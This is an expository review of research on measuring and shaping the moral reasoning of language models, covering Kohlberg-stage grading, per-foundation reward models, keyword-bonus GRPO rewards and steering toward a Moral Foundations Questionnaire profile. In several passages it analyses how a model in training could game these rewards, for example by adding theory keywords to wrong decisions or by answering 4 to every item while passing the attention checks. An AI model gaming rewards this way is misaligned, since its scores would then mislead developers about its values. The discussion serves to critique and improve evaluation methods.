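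The strongest evidence for ventriloquism would be a mismatch between reasons and decisions. Kasat and colleagues report that some models gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices more typical of Stage 3 or 4. They call this "moral decoupling" and found it most in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Across all models, though, reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

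The mismatches also may not be real. The charts divide choices into rule-breaking and rule-following, and label rule-breaking as the principled option. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. A doctor who tells a patient the truth because the patient has a right to decide about her own life is following a rule for a post-conventional reason, and this coding would apparently count the doctor as inconsistent. If developers used the same coding to add a bonus for matching reasons to choices, they would be training the model to break rules.

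### Testing the role of alignment training

The study's data give little support to the claim that alignment training in particular is responsible. Training type had no significant main effect on the stage (p = 0.065). A p-value that close to the usual threshold doesn't rule out an effect, but the test couldn't have settled the question anyway, because it compared general chat models with coding and reasoning models, all of which had already been trained to follow instructions. It included no base models, which are trained only to predict text. The analysis also treats 234 results from just 13 models as separate observations.

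Kasat and colleagues use a coding model, Qwen3-30B Coder, as a partial control because, they say, it received less moral training. They report that it had a sparser moral vocabulary and a lower average stage than comparable general models. But its average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, the general model closest to it in size. They describe their overall conclusion as a correlational inference, not a proven cause.

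Models may instead learn this way of talking from the text they are first trained on, which includes textbooks and essays about the Heinz dilemma. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions and found that the base models' internal activations already distinguished the five moral foundations. Tuning selectively changed this structure. The result concerns foundations, not stages, and does not show whether tuning changes which moral ideas a model expresses.

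A direct test would give the same dilemmas to the base and tuned versions of one model and have human scorers grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. If the base model's coherent answers were already at Stages 5 and 6, alignment training could not be the main cause. If the base model's coherent answers were spread over the lower stages and the tuned model's were not, the hypothesis would be much more plausible. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) used a similar design for other values, comparing Qwen2.5-32B with its tuned version under the same prompts and the same judge. The paper describes this comparison as preliminary because it covers only one model family.

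Formatting could easily spoil such a test. Base models continue text and don't reliably answer questions, so researchers would need to supply a fixed opening for the answer. Tuned models expect a chat template, a set of markers around each message. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared how often models chose an action they had judged wrong in the same situations with and without pressure. Reading some of the tuned models without their template reversed the sign of a measured gap. Researchers would therefore have to test the tuned model both with and without its template before attributing a difference to training.

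Comparing a base model with its tuned version would still treat tuning as a single step. Reblitz-Richardson also compared two tuning recipes applied to the same Llama-3.1 weights. The model tuned with Meta's recipe acted against its own judgment more often under pressure, while Tulu 3, tuned by the research institute Ai2, showed no detectable gap. Stage grades could depend on the recipe too. Researchers could test which step matters by using the design of *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which trained models along five paths. All five began with supervised fine-tuning, but they differed in whether they then added training on preferred answers, reinforcement learning or both, and in what order.

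The cleanest test would be to tune two copies of one base model, one on ordinary questions with no moral content and the other on the same questions plus preferences between moral answers. If only the second copy's answers reached Stages 5 and 6, the moral preferences would be the cause of the rhetoric, but the result wouldn't show whether there was any moral reasoning behind it. To test for that, Kasat and colleagues propose dilemmas in which the impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the right action. Researchers could also change a single fact, so that Heinz learns the drug doesn't work, and check whether the model's decision changes.

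### Human graders and models in a teacher's role

Human scorers have graded models' free-text answers in at least one large study, and the results look quite different. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, asked 14 models to play a teacher and respond to 88 dilemmas from school and university life, such as whether to keep a confidence or follow school rules. Nine experts in education and ethics placed each answer at one of Kohlberg's three levels and settled disagreements by majority vote. They agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.799 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

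The score is the average level, so 2 means conventional and 3 post-conventional. In English the models scored from 1.97 to 2.81. DeepSeek R1 scored 1.97, so the experts judged it conventional almost throughout, whereas the model judges in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* gave it an average stage of 5.33. The two studies used different dilemmas and graders, and only one cast the model as a teacher, so it's impossible to say which difference mattered. Still, the results suggest that high stages are less fixed in a model than Kasat and colleagues believe. Giving the same answers to human experts and model judges would show how much the score depends on the grader.

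In Chinese, scores ranged from 2.48 to 2.93, and DeepSeek R1 jumped to 2.92. Jiang and colleagues attribute such jumps to language and culture, especially in models of Chinese origin. But culture can't easily explain why two sizes of Qwen2.5 rose from 1.99 to above 2.8 while a third barely moved, from 2.74 to 2.72. A developer who rewarded the English score would see plenty of room for DeepSeek R1 to improve, but almost none if they rewarded the Chinese score instead.

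The same study suggests that choosing between models by stage score could favor the one that gives more harmful answers. Jiang and colleagues ran Qwen3-235B with and without its reasoning mode. With reasoning on, its English stage score rose from 2.68 to 2.81, but its share of harmful answers when playing a teacher with a flaw such as laziness or offensiveness also rose, from 68 to 89 percent. The stage comparison is shaky because the published tables give the non-reasoning mode identical scores in English and Chinese on all five types of dilemma, which looks like a copying error. The rise in harmful answers doesn't depend on those tables.

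## Training one reward model for each moral foundation

Kohlberg's stages are ranked in a single order, so one number can serve as the reward. Moral foundations theory doesn't rank its five foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), so a developer who wants to train on them needs a separate reward for each and a way to combine them. Dognin, Rios and colleagues at IBM (2024) built a similar system in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*. They trained five copies of a language model, one for each foundation, then trained another model to merge their answers to suit a particular user.

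### From everyday rules to five rewards

The rewards come from *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), a large collection of moral rules. Crowd workers read one-sentence situations, many taken from Reddit and an advice column, and wrote rules such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers then split each rule into an action and a judgment. They marked which foundations the rule involved and placed the judgment on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good".

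Dognin and colleagues reduced this scale to two values, 0 for the negative judgments and 1 for all the others. For each foundation, they trained a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) to predict the value. The reward for a text is the classifier's estimate of the probability that its value is 1.

They then fine-tuned Open Assistant, a chat model with 12 billion parameters, five times, using a different reward each time. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the model. The training questions came from *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of chatbot conversations with moral annotations.

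### Weighing the foundations for a user

Each user has a weight vector c, a list of five numbers showing how much they care about each foundation. If r is the list of five rewards an answer receives, the answer's value to that user is:

r · c = r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + r₃c₃ + r₄c₄ + r₅c₅

One prompt in the corpus asks the chatbot whether it ever smokes marijuana illegally. Suppose it could reply either that it smokes to relax or that it doesn't because smoking is against the law. The rewards and weights below are invented, as are the two users, Ana and Ben.

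| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for "I smoke to relax" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Reward for "No, it's illegal" | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ana's weights | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ben's weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With Ana's weights, the relaxed answer scores 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.08 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.75 and the law-abiding answer scores 0.71. With Ben's weights, the relaxed answer scores 0.64 and the law-abiding answer scores 0.78. A model trained on Ana's weights would learn to give the relaxed answer, while a model trained on Ben's would learn to give the law-abiding one.

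Equal weights don't give the foundations equal influence. Before training, Open Assistant averaged about 0.92 on the authority reward but only 0.74 on the loyalty reward. A model trained with equal weights would therefore have about three times as much to gain from improving on loyalty as from improving on authority. The difference may be weak evidence about the model's values, because five separately trained classifiers needn't use the same scale. A developer would have to put the rewards on a common scale before the weights could reflect how much each foundation is meant to count.

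Dognin and colleagues use the weighted sum to define the problem, but they don't train any model to maximize it. Each of the five models is trained to maximize a single reward. The model that merges their answers receives a question, a weight vector and the five answers, and is trained with supervised fine-tuning to reproduce an answer that a human annotator wrote. The weights affect its output only as far as they helped it predict the annotators' answers during training. The paper doesn't report an obvious test, which would be to ask the same question with two people's weights and see whether readers could tell which answer was meant for whom.

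### What the scores show

Dognin and colleagues tested the five models on 5,000 questions they had kept out of training. The table gives the average reward as a percentage.

| Foundation | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 91.6 | 98.8 | 7.3 |
| Fairness | 85.2 | 92.4 | 7.2 |
| Purity | 78.4 | 93.1 | 14.7 |
| Care | 74.7 | 96.7 | 22.0 |
| Loyalty | 74.4 | 98.2 | 23.8 |

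These gains show that PPO raised the rewards and that the increase carried over to new questions. They are much weaker evidence that the models' values changed, because the classifier that scored each model had also supplied its rewards during training. The care model's score would also have risen if it had learned to use wording that its classifier overrates. Human raters, or a classifier trained on different data, could have checked for this.

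The table also doesn't show how each model scored on the other four rewards. If the care model gained 20 points on loyalty as well, the five classifiers would mostly be measuring the same thing, perhaps general pleasantness. Scoring every model with every classifier would settle this, and it would take only 20 averages beyond the five the paper already has.

Dognin and colleagues evaluated the complete system with ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words and word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE was designed to evaluate summaries and is a poor measure of moral agreement. If the reference answer is "You should report him", the answer "You should not report him" contains all four words in the right order and gets 0.89 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, the version based on the longest shared sequence. The answer "Telling the police is the right thing to do" agrees with the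 reference but gets 0.

The merged system generally had the highest ROUGE scores, but it had trained on about 91,000 examples from the corpus, while the Llama 2 models it was compared with had only a few examples in their prompts. One of those Llama models had to combine the five moral models' answers, and it scored lowest. The merged system's advantage may therefore come from having learned how the annotators write. Dognin and colleagues could have tested this by fine-tuning Open Assistant on the same reference answers without giving it the five models' answers.

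### What the reward measures

A high care reward means the classifier predicts that annotators would describe the behaviour as acceptable or better, within the category of rules about care and harm. It doesn't measure how much concern for others the behaviour shows. On the five-step scale, wearing clothes is an example of "expected" behaviour, and buying groceries for a struggling neighbour is "very good". The IBM labels turn both into a 1, so the classifier isn't trained to score generosity above ordinary decency. A bland answer that offends nobody could therefore score very well on all five rewards.

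The reward also differs from a score on the MFQ. Two people may both avoid degrading behaviour even though one considers purity central to morality and the other hardly thinks about it. They would get very different purity scores on the MFQ, but their behaviour could earn the same purity reward. In the IBM system, the closest thing to an MFQ profile is the user's weight vector, which developers supply from outside. Raising the purity reward from 78 to 93 percent doesn't show that the model would score higher on the MFQ's purity items.

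The labels may also differ from what the people who applied them believed, because Forbes and colleagues told workers to transcribe the judgment in each rule even if they disagreed with it. One rule is that it is OK to want to take revenge, and a worker who disagreed would still have had to mark this as acceptable. Workers could express disagreement in a separate estimate of how many people would agree with the judgment. The rewards, as Dognin and colleagues describe them, leave out this estimate, so a rule that few people accept counts as much as one that nearly everyone does.

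Finally, the classifiers learned from short descriptions of actions but had to grade chatbot replies. Ziems and colleagues found that this kind of change matters in a related task, where they trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write moral rules about chatbot conversations. More than 80 percent of its rules were well formed when it learned from their own corpus, but only 64 percent were when it learned from Social Chemistry. Writing rules is harder than classifying replies, so the IBM classifiers could have a smaller drop in performance, but the IBM paper doesn't measure it.

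### Who the annotators were

The rewards depend on which actions people described as bad, so it matters who those people were. Forbes and colleagues limited their study to English-speaking cultures in North America. The public dataset contains no information about the annotators, so *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) had to request details such as gender, age and income from the dataset's creators.

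Much more is known about the 186 people who annotated the Moral Integrity Corpus and wrote the reference answers used in the IBM system. All were workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Ziems and colleagues asked about their politics and gave them a short form of the MFQ. A quarter leaned conservative, and these workers wrote 22 percent of the annotations. Liberal workers put more weight on care and fairness than on the other foundations, while conservative workers weighted the five more evenly, much like the invented Ana and Ben. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) also reports a liberal tilt among its annotators.

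For each chatbot reply, three workers independently wrote a moral rule, labelled its foundations and wrote a better answer that was neutral or fitted their rule. The rules for the marijuana prompt include both "It is bad to use harmful substances" and "It's okay to try recreational drugs", so an answer that agrees with one worker can contradict another. An automatic score still treats whichever reference answer it is given as correct. The workers were also mostly liberal, so a user who puts a high weight on authority would probably get the kind of answer this group wrote when they thought of authority, which may not be what people who value authority would say.

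The workers also often disagreed about which foundation a rule belonged to. When Ziems and colleagues compared human labels for the same rules, the F1 score for agreement (100 is perfect) was 57 for care, 38 for authority and 31 for purity. Any system that trains a separate model on each of these categories will have the same unclear boundaries between them.

### The same corpus in 2026

A newer method, described in *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu, 2026), drops the user's weights. The researchers also began with five copies of Open Assistant, but they divided the Moral Integrity Corpus by foundation and trained each copy on its own part. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

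To answer a question, all five models respond, and a small OpenAI model splits their responses into short moral claims. The system forms every pair of claims, and a classifier gives each pair five scores, one for each foundation. The system combines these five sets of scores in 104 ways, keeps the five combinations that differ most from the rest, and repeats the process for up to six rounds. It then averages the final rankings and has the OpenAI model turn the winning pair into an answer. Some combinations give more weight to scores that follow an unusual pattern. Unlike Ana's and Ben's weights, these weights come from the statistics of the scores, not from what a user values.

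Wu and colleagues use BERTScore to compare the answers with those of the annotators. BERTScore measures similarity of meaning using a language model's representations of words. It depends less on exact wording than ROUGE does, but it still relies on the same references.

| Method | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Five full responses merged directly | 0.8621 |
| Best single model (loyalty) | 0.8663 |
| IBM system, better version | 0.8754 |
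| One pair of claims chosen at random | 0.8827 |
| Full 2026 method | 0.9098 |

A random pair of claims beats the IBM system. The annotators' answers are usually short, so much of the improvement comes from cutting long responses down to two claims. Going from the merged responses to a random pair accounts for 43 percent of the total gain over merging. Choosing the pair carefully accounts for the rest, but this shows only that the output is closer to the reference answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore misses aspects of value alignment and that human evaluation will be essential.

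The paper's own example concerns what the world would be like without global recycling. The five models produced 14 claims, which form 91 pairs. The claims in the winning pair are that pollution would increase and that recycling conserves the shared environment. They closely match the annotator's answer, but neither expresses loyalty, authority or purity. A system meant to represent several moral outlooks can apparently score well by leaving most of them out.

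An earlier version of the method has a more serious problem. Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026) report a BERTScore of 0.8849 in *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-agent system and Combinatorial Fusion*, but they picked the best of 26 candidates for each test question by comparing them with the reference answer. No deployed system would have that answer, so the score shows what the method could reach if it always picked the best candidate.

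### Rewarding decisions by ethical theory

The IBM rewards depend on how a classifier rates the wording of an answer, and the 2026 method selects for foundation scores. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) instead rewards a model for what it decides. Its targets are ethical theories, not moral foundations, but it trains and tests one model for each target in much the same way. The theories are utilitarianism, which favors the action that does the most good; deontology, which is based on duties and absolute prohibitions; and virtue ethics, which is concerned with what an action shows about a person's character.

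An and Du started with 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma under each theory and picked an action, which was then used as the correct answer for that theory. In one dilemma, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer is to kill him, while the answer under the other two theories is to refuse. An and Du kept only the dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, training on 119 and testing on another 50.

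The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, has 4 billion parameters. It was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that compares sampled answers to the same prompt, in this case four at a time. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the labelled action, lost 1 for choosing the other action and lost 3 if the decision was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points.

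A right decision with no keyword bonus earns 3, while a wrong decision with the full bonus earns only 1. An and Du argue that the bonus therefore can't produce superficial alignment. Any right answer does score higher than any wrong one, but if all four sampled answers choose the same action, only their keyword bonuses can differ. The update then teaches the model to use the keywords, even when all four decisions are wrong.

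An and Du measure success by calculating how often the model's choices match each theory's labels, then converting the three rates into scores that add up to 1.

| Training target | Score before | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

These scores differ from the percentage of dilemmas in which a model matches each theory. The conversion has a setting called the temperature, and a low temperature exaggerates differences. At a temperature of 0.25, for example, a model that matched virtue ethics 76 percent of the time and each of the other two theories 50 percent would score 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21, almost exactly the starting values.

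An and Du also chose the best checkpoint using the same 50 dilemmas on which they report the result, which inflates the scores. This matters most for the deontological model, which peaked halfway through training and then declined. The utilitarian improvement is probably too large for lucky selection to explain. That improvement is better evidence of transfer than the IBM results, because the model made different choices in dilemmas it hadn't trained on, and the test prompt didn't mention any theory. However, the new dilemmas had the same two-option format as the training dilemmas, and the same Claude model labeled both sets.

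Training towards virtue ethics made the score worse. An and Du suggest that the base model already leaned towards virtue ethics, so further training had little effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement. The labels may also lack a pattern that the model could learn from 119 examples. Whether a virtuous person would kill the wounded soldier depends on which virtues one has in mind, and Claude may have emphasized courage in one dilemma and compassion in the next. Having Claude label the dilemmas several times, and asking people trained in virtue ethics to do the same, would show whether the labels are consistent enough to learn.

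## Moving a model to a chosen Moral Foundations Questionnaire profile

The IBM reward models rate the text a model writes. A developer could instead use the MFQ itself, by choosing a profile of scores and changing the model until its answers match it. Researchers have tried this with prompts and steering vectors. Their measures of success could also serve as training rewards, so flaws in those measures matter.

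### From thirty answers to a profile

The standard version of the questionnaire, the MFQ-30, has two parts, each with 15 scored items, three per foundation. In the first part, respondents rate how relevant considerations such as whether someone suffered emotionally are to their moral judgments. In the second, they rate how much they agree with moral statements, for example that compassion for people who are suffering is the most crucial virtue. The self-scoring form, *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), numbers the answers from 0 to 5 and adds up the six answers for each foundation, giving a score from 0 to 30. Other versions number the answers from 1 to 6, so their scores run from 6 to 36.

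The sum combines ratings of relevance with ratings of agreement. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analysed five samples totalling 464,229 people. Their statistical model fitted the answers much better when it allowed for the difference between relevance items and agreement items. A score therefore depends partly on how people use each format. A language model that learned to rate every consideration as relevant would raise all five of its scores without agreeing more strongly with any moral statement.

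The MFQ-2, a revised questionnaire, splits fairness into equality and proportionality (people getting what they have earned) and keeps the other four foundations. Wild, Fobi and Möhring describe it as having 36 items on six scales. *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023) developed it with data from 25 populations, because much of psychology relies on samples from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. Researchers usually average the answers instead of adding them up. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, averages its five-point items.

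*Decoding morality across cultures* (PsyPost, 2024) reports that conservatives scored higher on proportionality and liberals put more weight on equality. The old fairness score combined the two, so a target for it doesn't specify which one the model should prioritize.

### What prompts did to GPT-3

The GPT-3 experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues is old, but it shows how easily a prompt can hit a target for the wrong reason. They scored the model by asking each question 50 times and taking the most common answer. These are the prompts they selected, with the average donation that followed each one:

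| Foundation | Prompt | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | "You do not like to cause harm." | $88 |
| Fairness | "You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity." | $108 |
| Loyalty | "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." | $145 |
| Authority | "You believe in traditional roles." | $98 |
| Purity | "You believe that some people are more important than others." | $112 |
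| None | | $93 |

The search selected the purity prompt because it produced the highest relative purity score, even though the prompt has nothing to do with purity. Someone who saw only the score would have thought the search had worked.

The table also shows that most of the 39 percent gap between the care and loyalty prompts comes from the loyalty prompt, which raised the donation by $52, while the care prompt barely changed it. The loyalty prompt mentions sacrifice, which could easily make a model more willing to give money away, regardless of any effect on loyalty.

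When Abdulhai and colleagues told GPT-3 that it was politically conservative, its profile moved further from that of real conservatives than it had been with no prompt. The model put less weight on fairness, which human conservatives value highly. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training data.

Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, found a similar mismatch in open models. Models with a conservative persona were further from conservative respondents than models with a liberal persona were from liberal ones (mean squared error of 0.97 against 0.67). Answers also varied more between repetitions when the model had a persona, and the "moderate" persona was the least stable. His example prompt lists answers from 0 to 5 but tells the model to respond only with 1 to 5, which rules out strong disagreement and may have affected the scores.

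More recent models also change their profiles to suit a persona. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), one persona raised authority and purity scores while another lowered almost every score. Profiles also differed by language when *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave the same models the MFQ in six languages. However, according to a note left in the text, the results for particular languages come from an earlier set and still need updating. A developer who reached a target profile in English would have to check whether the model kept it in other languages, such as Russian.

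### Six models and 1,282 Norwegians

In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) set a more specific target, the average profile of 1,282 Norwegians who answered the questionnaire in a 2021 web panel. They tested six open models: Google's Gemma 4 E4B, three Qwen models, and two NorMistral models that a group at the University of Oslo specialised for Norwegian.

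The researchers first asked each model to write a number, but NorMistral wrote prose and the smallest Qwen model mostly repeated one digit. They therefore calculated each answer from the model's next-token probabilities. For each item, they took the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6, rescaled them to add up to 1, and used them to compute a weighted average of the digits. A model that gives 4 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each scores 4.5. They also had to end the prompt with the Norwegian word for "Answer:", because without it the smaller NorMistral model almost always chose 1.

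This method produces a score even if the model's answers don't depend on the question. The MFQ has two control items to catch inattentive people. In the English form, one asks whether being good at maths is relevant to right and wrong, and the other asks whether it is better to do good than to do bad. A model passed if it answered 3 or lower on the first and 4 or higher on the second. Andersen and Dichas calculated the probability of passing both and required it to be at least 92.2 percent, the share of the Norwegian respondents who passed.

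Both NorMistral models and Qwen2.5-1.5B failed, even though their average scores looked close to the Norwegian ones. The other three models, Gemma, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, passed. But when the researchers reversed the scale so that 1 meant the strongest agreement, Qwen3-8B's probability of passing fell from 99 to 30 percent, little better than the 25 percent expected from picking digits at random. Qwen3-8B had apparently been responding more to the position of the digits than to their meaning.

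To measure how far a model was from the Norwegian average, Andersen and Dichas used the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the model's five scores and μ is the list of the five Norwegian averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much Norwegians vary on each scale and how the scales vary together. If the scales were uncorrelated, d² would be the sum of the five squared differences, with each difference measured in standard deviations. But Norwegians who score high on care also tend to score high on fairness, so a model that is high on both gets a smaller penalty than it would if the two were unrelated.

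This improves on the sum of absolute differences that Abdulhai and colleagues used, because a three-point error counts for more on a scale where people's scores vary little, but it still measures the distance to a single point.

Reversing the scale changed the distances a great deal, cutting Gemma's d² from 5.42 to 2.80 and Qwen3-14B's from 8.98 to 4.42. The researchers couldn't tell which order was more accurate, so they averaged the two sets of scores and calculated d² from this average, which they call the midpoint. Gemma's midpoint d² was 3.65. It differed from the Norwegian average mainly by scoring about 6 points higher on both care and fairness.

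### A persona that asks for moderation

Andersen and Dichas then put a short persona in front of the questionnaire. It cut d² sharply in all three models that had passed the attention check:

| Model | d² without persona | d² with persona | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3.65 | 2.05 | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.26 | 2.37 | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B (normal scale order only) | 11.59 | 2.69 | 77% |

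Reversing the answer scale should not change a moral profile, but it cut Gemma's d² by 48 percent and Qwen3-14B's by 51 percent. For Gemma, this effect was about as large as the persona's.

The persona describes an adult Norwegian, picked at random for a survey of moral intuitions, who probably has slightly more education than average and grew up in a Nordic welfare society. It also describes this person's moral outlook as "moderate" and typical of the Norwegian population. Andersen and Dichas find the persona's effect striking because, they say, it contains no information about how the Norwegian answers were distributed. It gives no scores, answer frequencies or examples, but describing a typical outlook as "moderate" is information about the distribution, because it instructs the model to stay near the middle. Gemma had been giving very high scores on care and fairness, and this instruction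 could lower them even if the model knew nothing about Norway.

The researchers wrote another persona that would have been an obvious control, since it describes a Norwegian survey respondent without mentioning moderation or the welfare state, but they don't report its d². Another useful control would be a persona that asks for moderation without mentioning Norway. If it worked equally well, the result would have little to do with Norwegian morality. The paper also doesn't give the five foundation scores under the original persona, so readers can't tell whether the models came to resemble the Norwegian pattern or merely gave less extreme answers.

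The persona's last line, which says that the respondent answers honestly and attentively, raises a similar problem. With the persona, Qwen3-8B's probability of passing the attention check under the reversed scale rose from about 30 to about 98 percent. Andersen and Dichas take this as a sign that, for some models, the questionnaire measures nothing stable until the model is playing a respondent. They may be right, but the persona also told the model to pay attention. The other three models' chances of passing stayed between 17 and 33 percent even with the persona.

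### Why flat answers get close to the average

A d² of 2.05 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. One useful comparison is a respondent who answers 4 to every item without reading any of them. Six answers of 4 add up to 24 on each foundation:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 |
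| Standard deviation | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Answering 4 throughout | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Difference in standard deviations | −0.64 | −0.79 | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.80 |

The squared differences in the last row add up to about 2.15. Including the correlations between the scales brings d² to 2.04. Andersen and Dichas don't make this calculation, but it uses only the averages, standard deviations and correlations they publish. The respondent who ignored every question is as close to the Norwegian average as Gemma was with the persona.

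Norwegians are, on average, much further from their national average than someone who answers 4 throughout. On each scale, the squared difference from the average, measured in standard deviations, averages 1 by definition, so with five uncorrelated scales d² averages 5. Correlations don't change this, because the average of d² is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, the five-by-five identity matrix, which is still 5. Real people are this far out because they have particular concerns, so that one cares a great deal about loyalty and another hardly at all. A flat respondent has no such concerns, and their d² comes only from the gaps between the five Norwegian averages and 24, all of which are smaller than one standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 84 percent of Norwegians are further from the national average than the flat respondent.

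By this standard, Gemma was closer to the average than a typical Norwegian even before steering. Lowering its d² from 3.65 to 2.05 made it more average, which is different from making it more like a Norwegian. A model that gives all six digits equal probability also does well. It scores 3.5 on every item and 21 on every foundation, and its d² is 3.78, almost the same as Gemma's without the persona.

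Both of these respondents would fail the attention check, since neither gives a low answer to the first control item and a high answer to the second. But the control items don't count towards the five scores, so a model in training could learn to answer those two correctly and give a 4 to the other thirty. If developers rewarded a low d² and required a pass on the check, this model would do about as well as Gemma with the persona.

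Developers could make this much harder by also rewarding the shape of the profile. Norwegians score about 5 to 7 points higher on care and fairness than on the other three foundations, and a flat profile has no such gap. Comparing the model's answers with the Norwegian average on each item would be stricter still. At a minimum, any study that reports a distance to a human average should also report a flat respondent's distance to it. Even with these changes, a perfect score would still go to a respondent who is average in every respect, which is different from matching the whole spread of a population's answers.

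### Steering with one pair of sentences

Andersen and Dichas also tried to move the profile by changing the models' internal activations, using the simplest form of activation addition (ActAdd). They ran two Norwegian sentences through the model, one about being deeply loyal to family, group and country and the other about betraying them without hesitation. They averaged each sentence's activations at layer 15 and subtracted one average from the other. They then added this difference, multiplied by 5, to the activations at the same layer while the model answered the questionnaire.

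The vectors didn't control foundations individually. In Gemma, the loyalty vector raised loyalty by 5.7 points, but it also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. Reversing the vector should have lowered loyalty, but it raised it by 1 point. In the two Qwen3 models, the same vector made the five scores nearly identical. A vector meant to raise care and fairness lowered all of Qwen3-14B's scores to about 8.8, close to the minimum of 6, and its d² rose from 9.0 to 31.5.

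The distance measure, d², can improve even when an intervention fails. The reversed loyalty vector was supposed to push Gemma towards betrayal, but it compressed the profile so that all five scores fell between 25 and 30. Gemma's d² dropped from 5.42 to 1.87, a better result than the persona's 2.05, although the comparison isn't exact because the persona's figure averages both scale orders.

The strength of the push is a likely cause of the failures. The researchers tried multipliers of 5, 10, 15 and 20 on one model, the smaller NorMistral, and chose 5 because higher values flattened the answers even more. They tried nothing below 5. NorMistral was also a poor model to tune on because it had failed the attention check. The researchers also used layer 15 in every model, although the models have between 28 and 42 layers.

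### Steering with hundreds of vignettes

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used a more careful version of the same idea on 14 models, seven base models and their tuned versions, and got much more regular results. The differences in method are large:

| | Norwegian study | *Tracing Moral Foundations* |
|---|---|---|
| Material for each vector | One pair of sentences | More than 200 short vignettes per category |
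| Layer | Always layer 15 | Best layer after testing all of them |
| Strength | 5 times the raw difference | At most 20% of the typical size of the layer's activations |
| Questionnaire | Norwegian MFQ-30 | MFQ-2 in English |

Each vignette describes one act, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. To make the care vector, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the care vignettes and subtracted the average for vignettes about breaches of social convention. Using many examples in the same format cancels out much of what is specific to any one example. In the Norwegian pairs, one sentence was usually a plain negation of the other, so the vector made from them may have captured negation or a negative tone as well as the moral concern.

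The researchers tried seven steering strengths, from −20 to +20 percent of the typical activation size, and fitted a straight line to the change in the matching MFQ-2 score. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the line fitted well and sloped in the intended direction. In the 11 models they checked, steering at these strengths lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by no more than 2.25 percentage points.

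The figure of 68 out of 70 overstates the method's success. The researchers picked the best layer for each combination using the same MFQ-2 answers they then reported, so some of the success comes from the search. Very small effects could also count, because most smooth responses look like a straight line over a short enough range. The slope for the tuned Llama-3.1-8B was 1.42, so the strongest push moved a score by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale. For the base version of Mistral-7B, the change was about 0.03 points.

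Prompts moved the scores much further. When Andersen and Dichas switched Gemma between a persona that valued care and fairness and one that valued loyalty, order and tradition, the scores for each group of values shifted by about 16 points on average, more than half the range. In the tuned Llama, going from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one moved the scores by about a seventh of the range. The comparison is rough because the questionnaires and models differ.

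To reach a chosen profile, a developer also needs to move one foundation without disturbing the others. *Tracing Moral Foundations* reports how each vector changed its own scale, but not how it changed the other four. It also averages equality and proportionality back into a single fairness score, so it can't show whether a vector moved one or both. Its analysis of the models' activations suggests that moving one foundation alone would be difficult. In all 14 models, text about loyalty and text about authority were almost indistinguishable along the direction meant to separate them. In 12 of the 14, fairness was closer to authority than to care. This is consistent with the Norwegian study, in which pushing Gemma on loyalty moved authority even more.

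### Effects on other questionnaires

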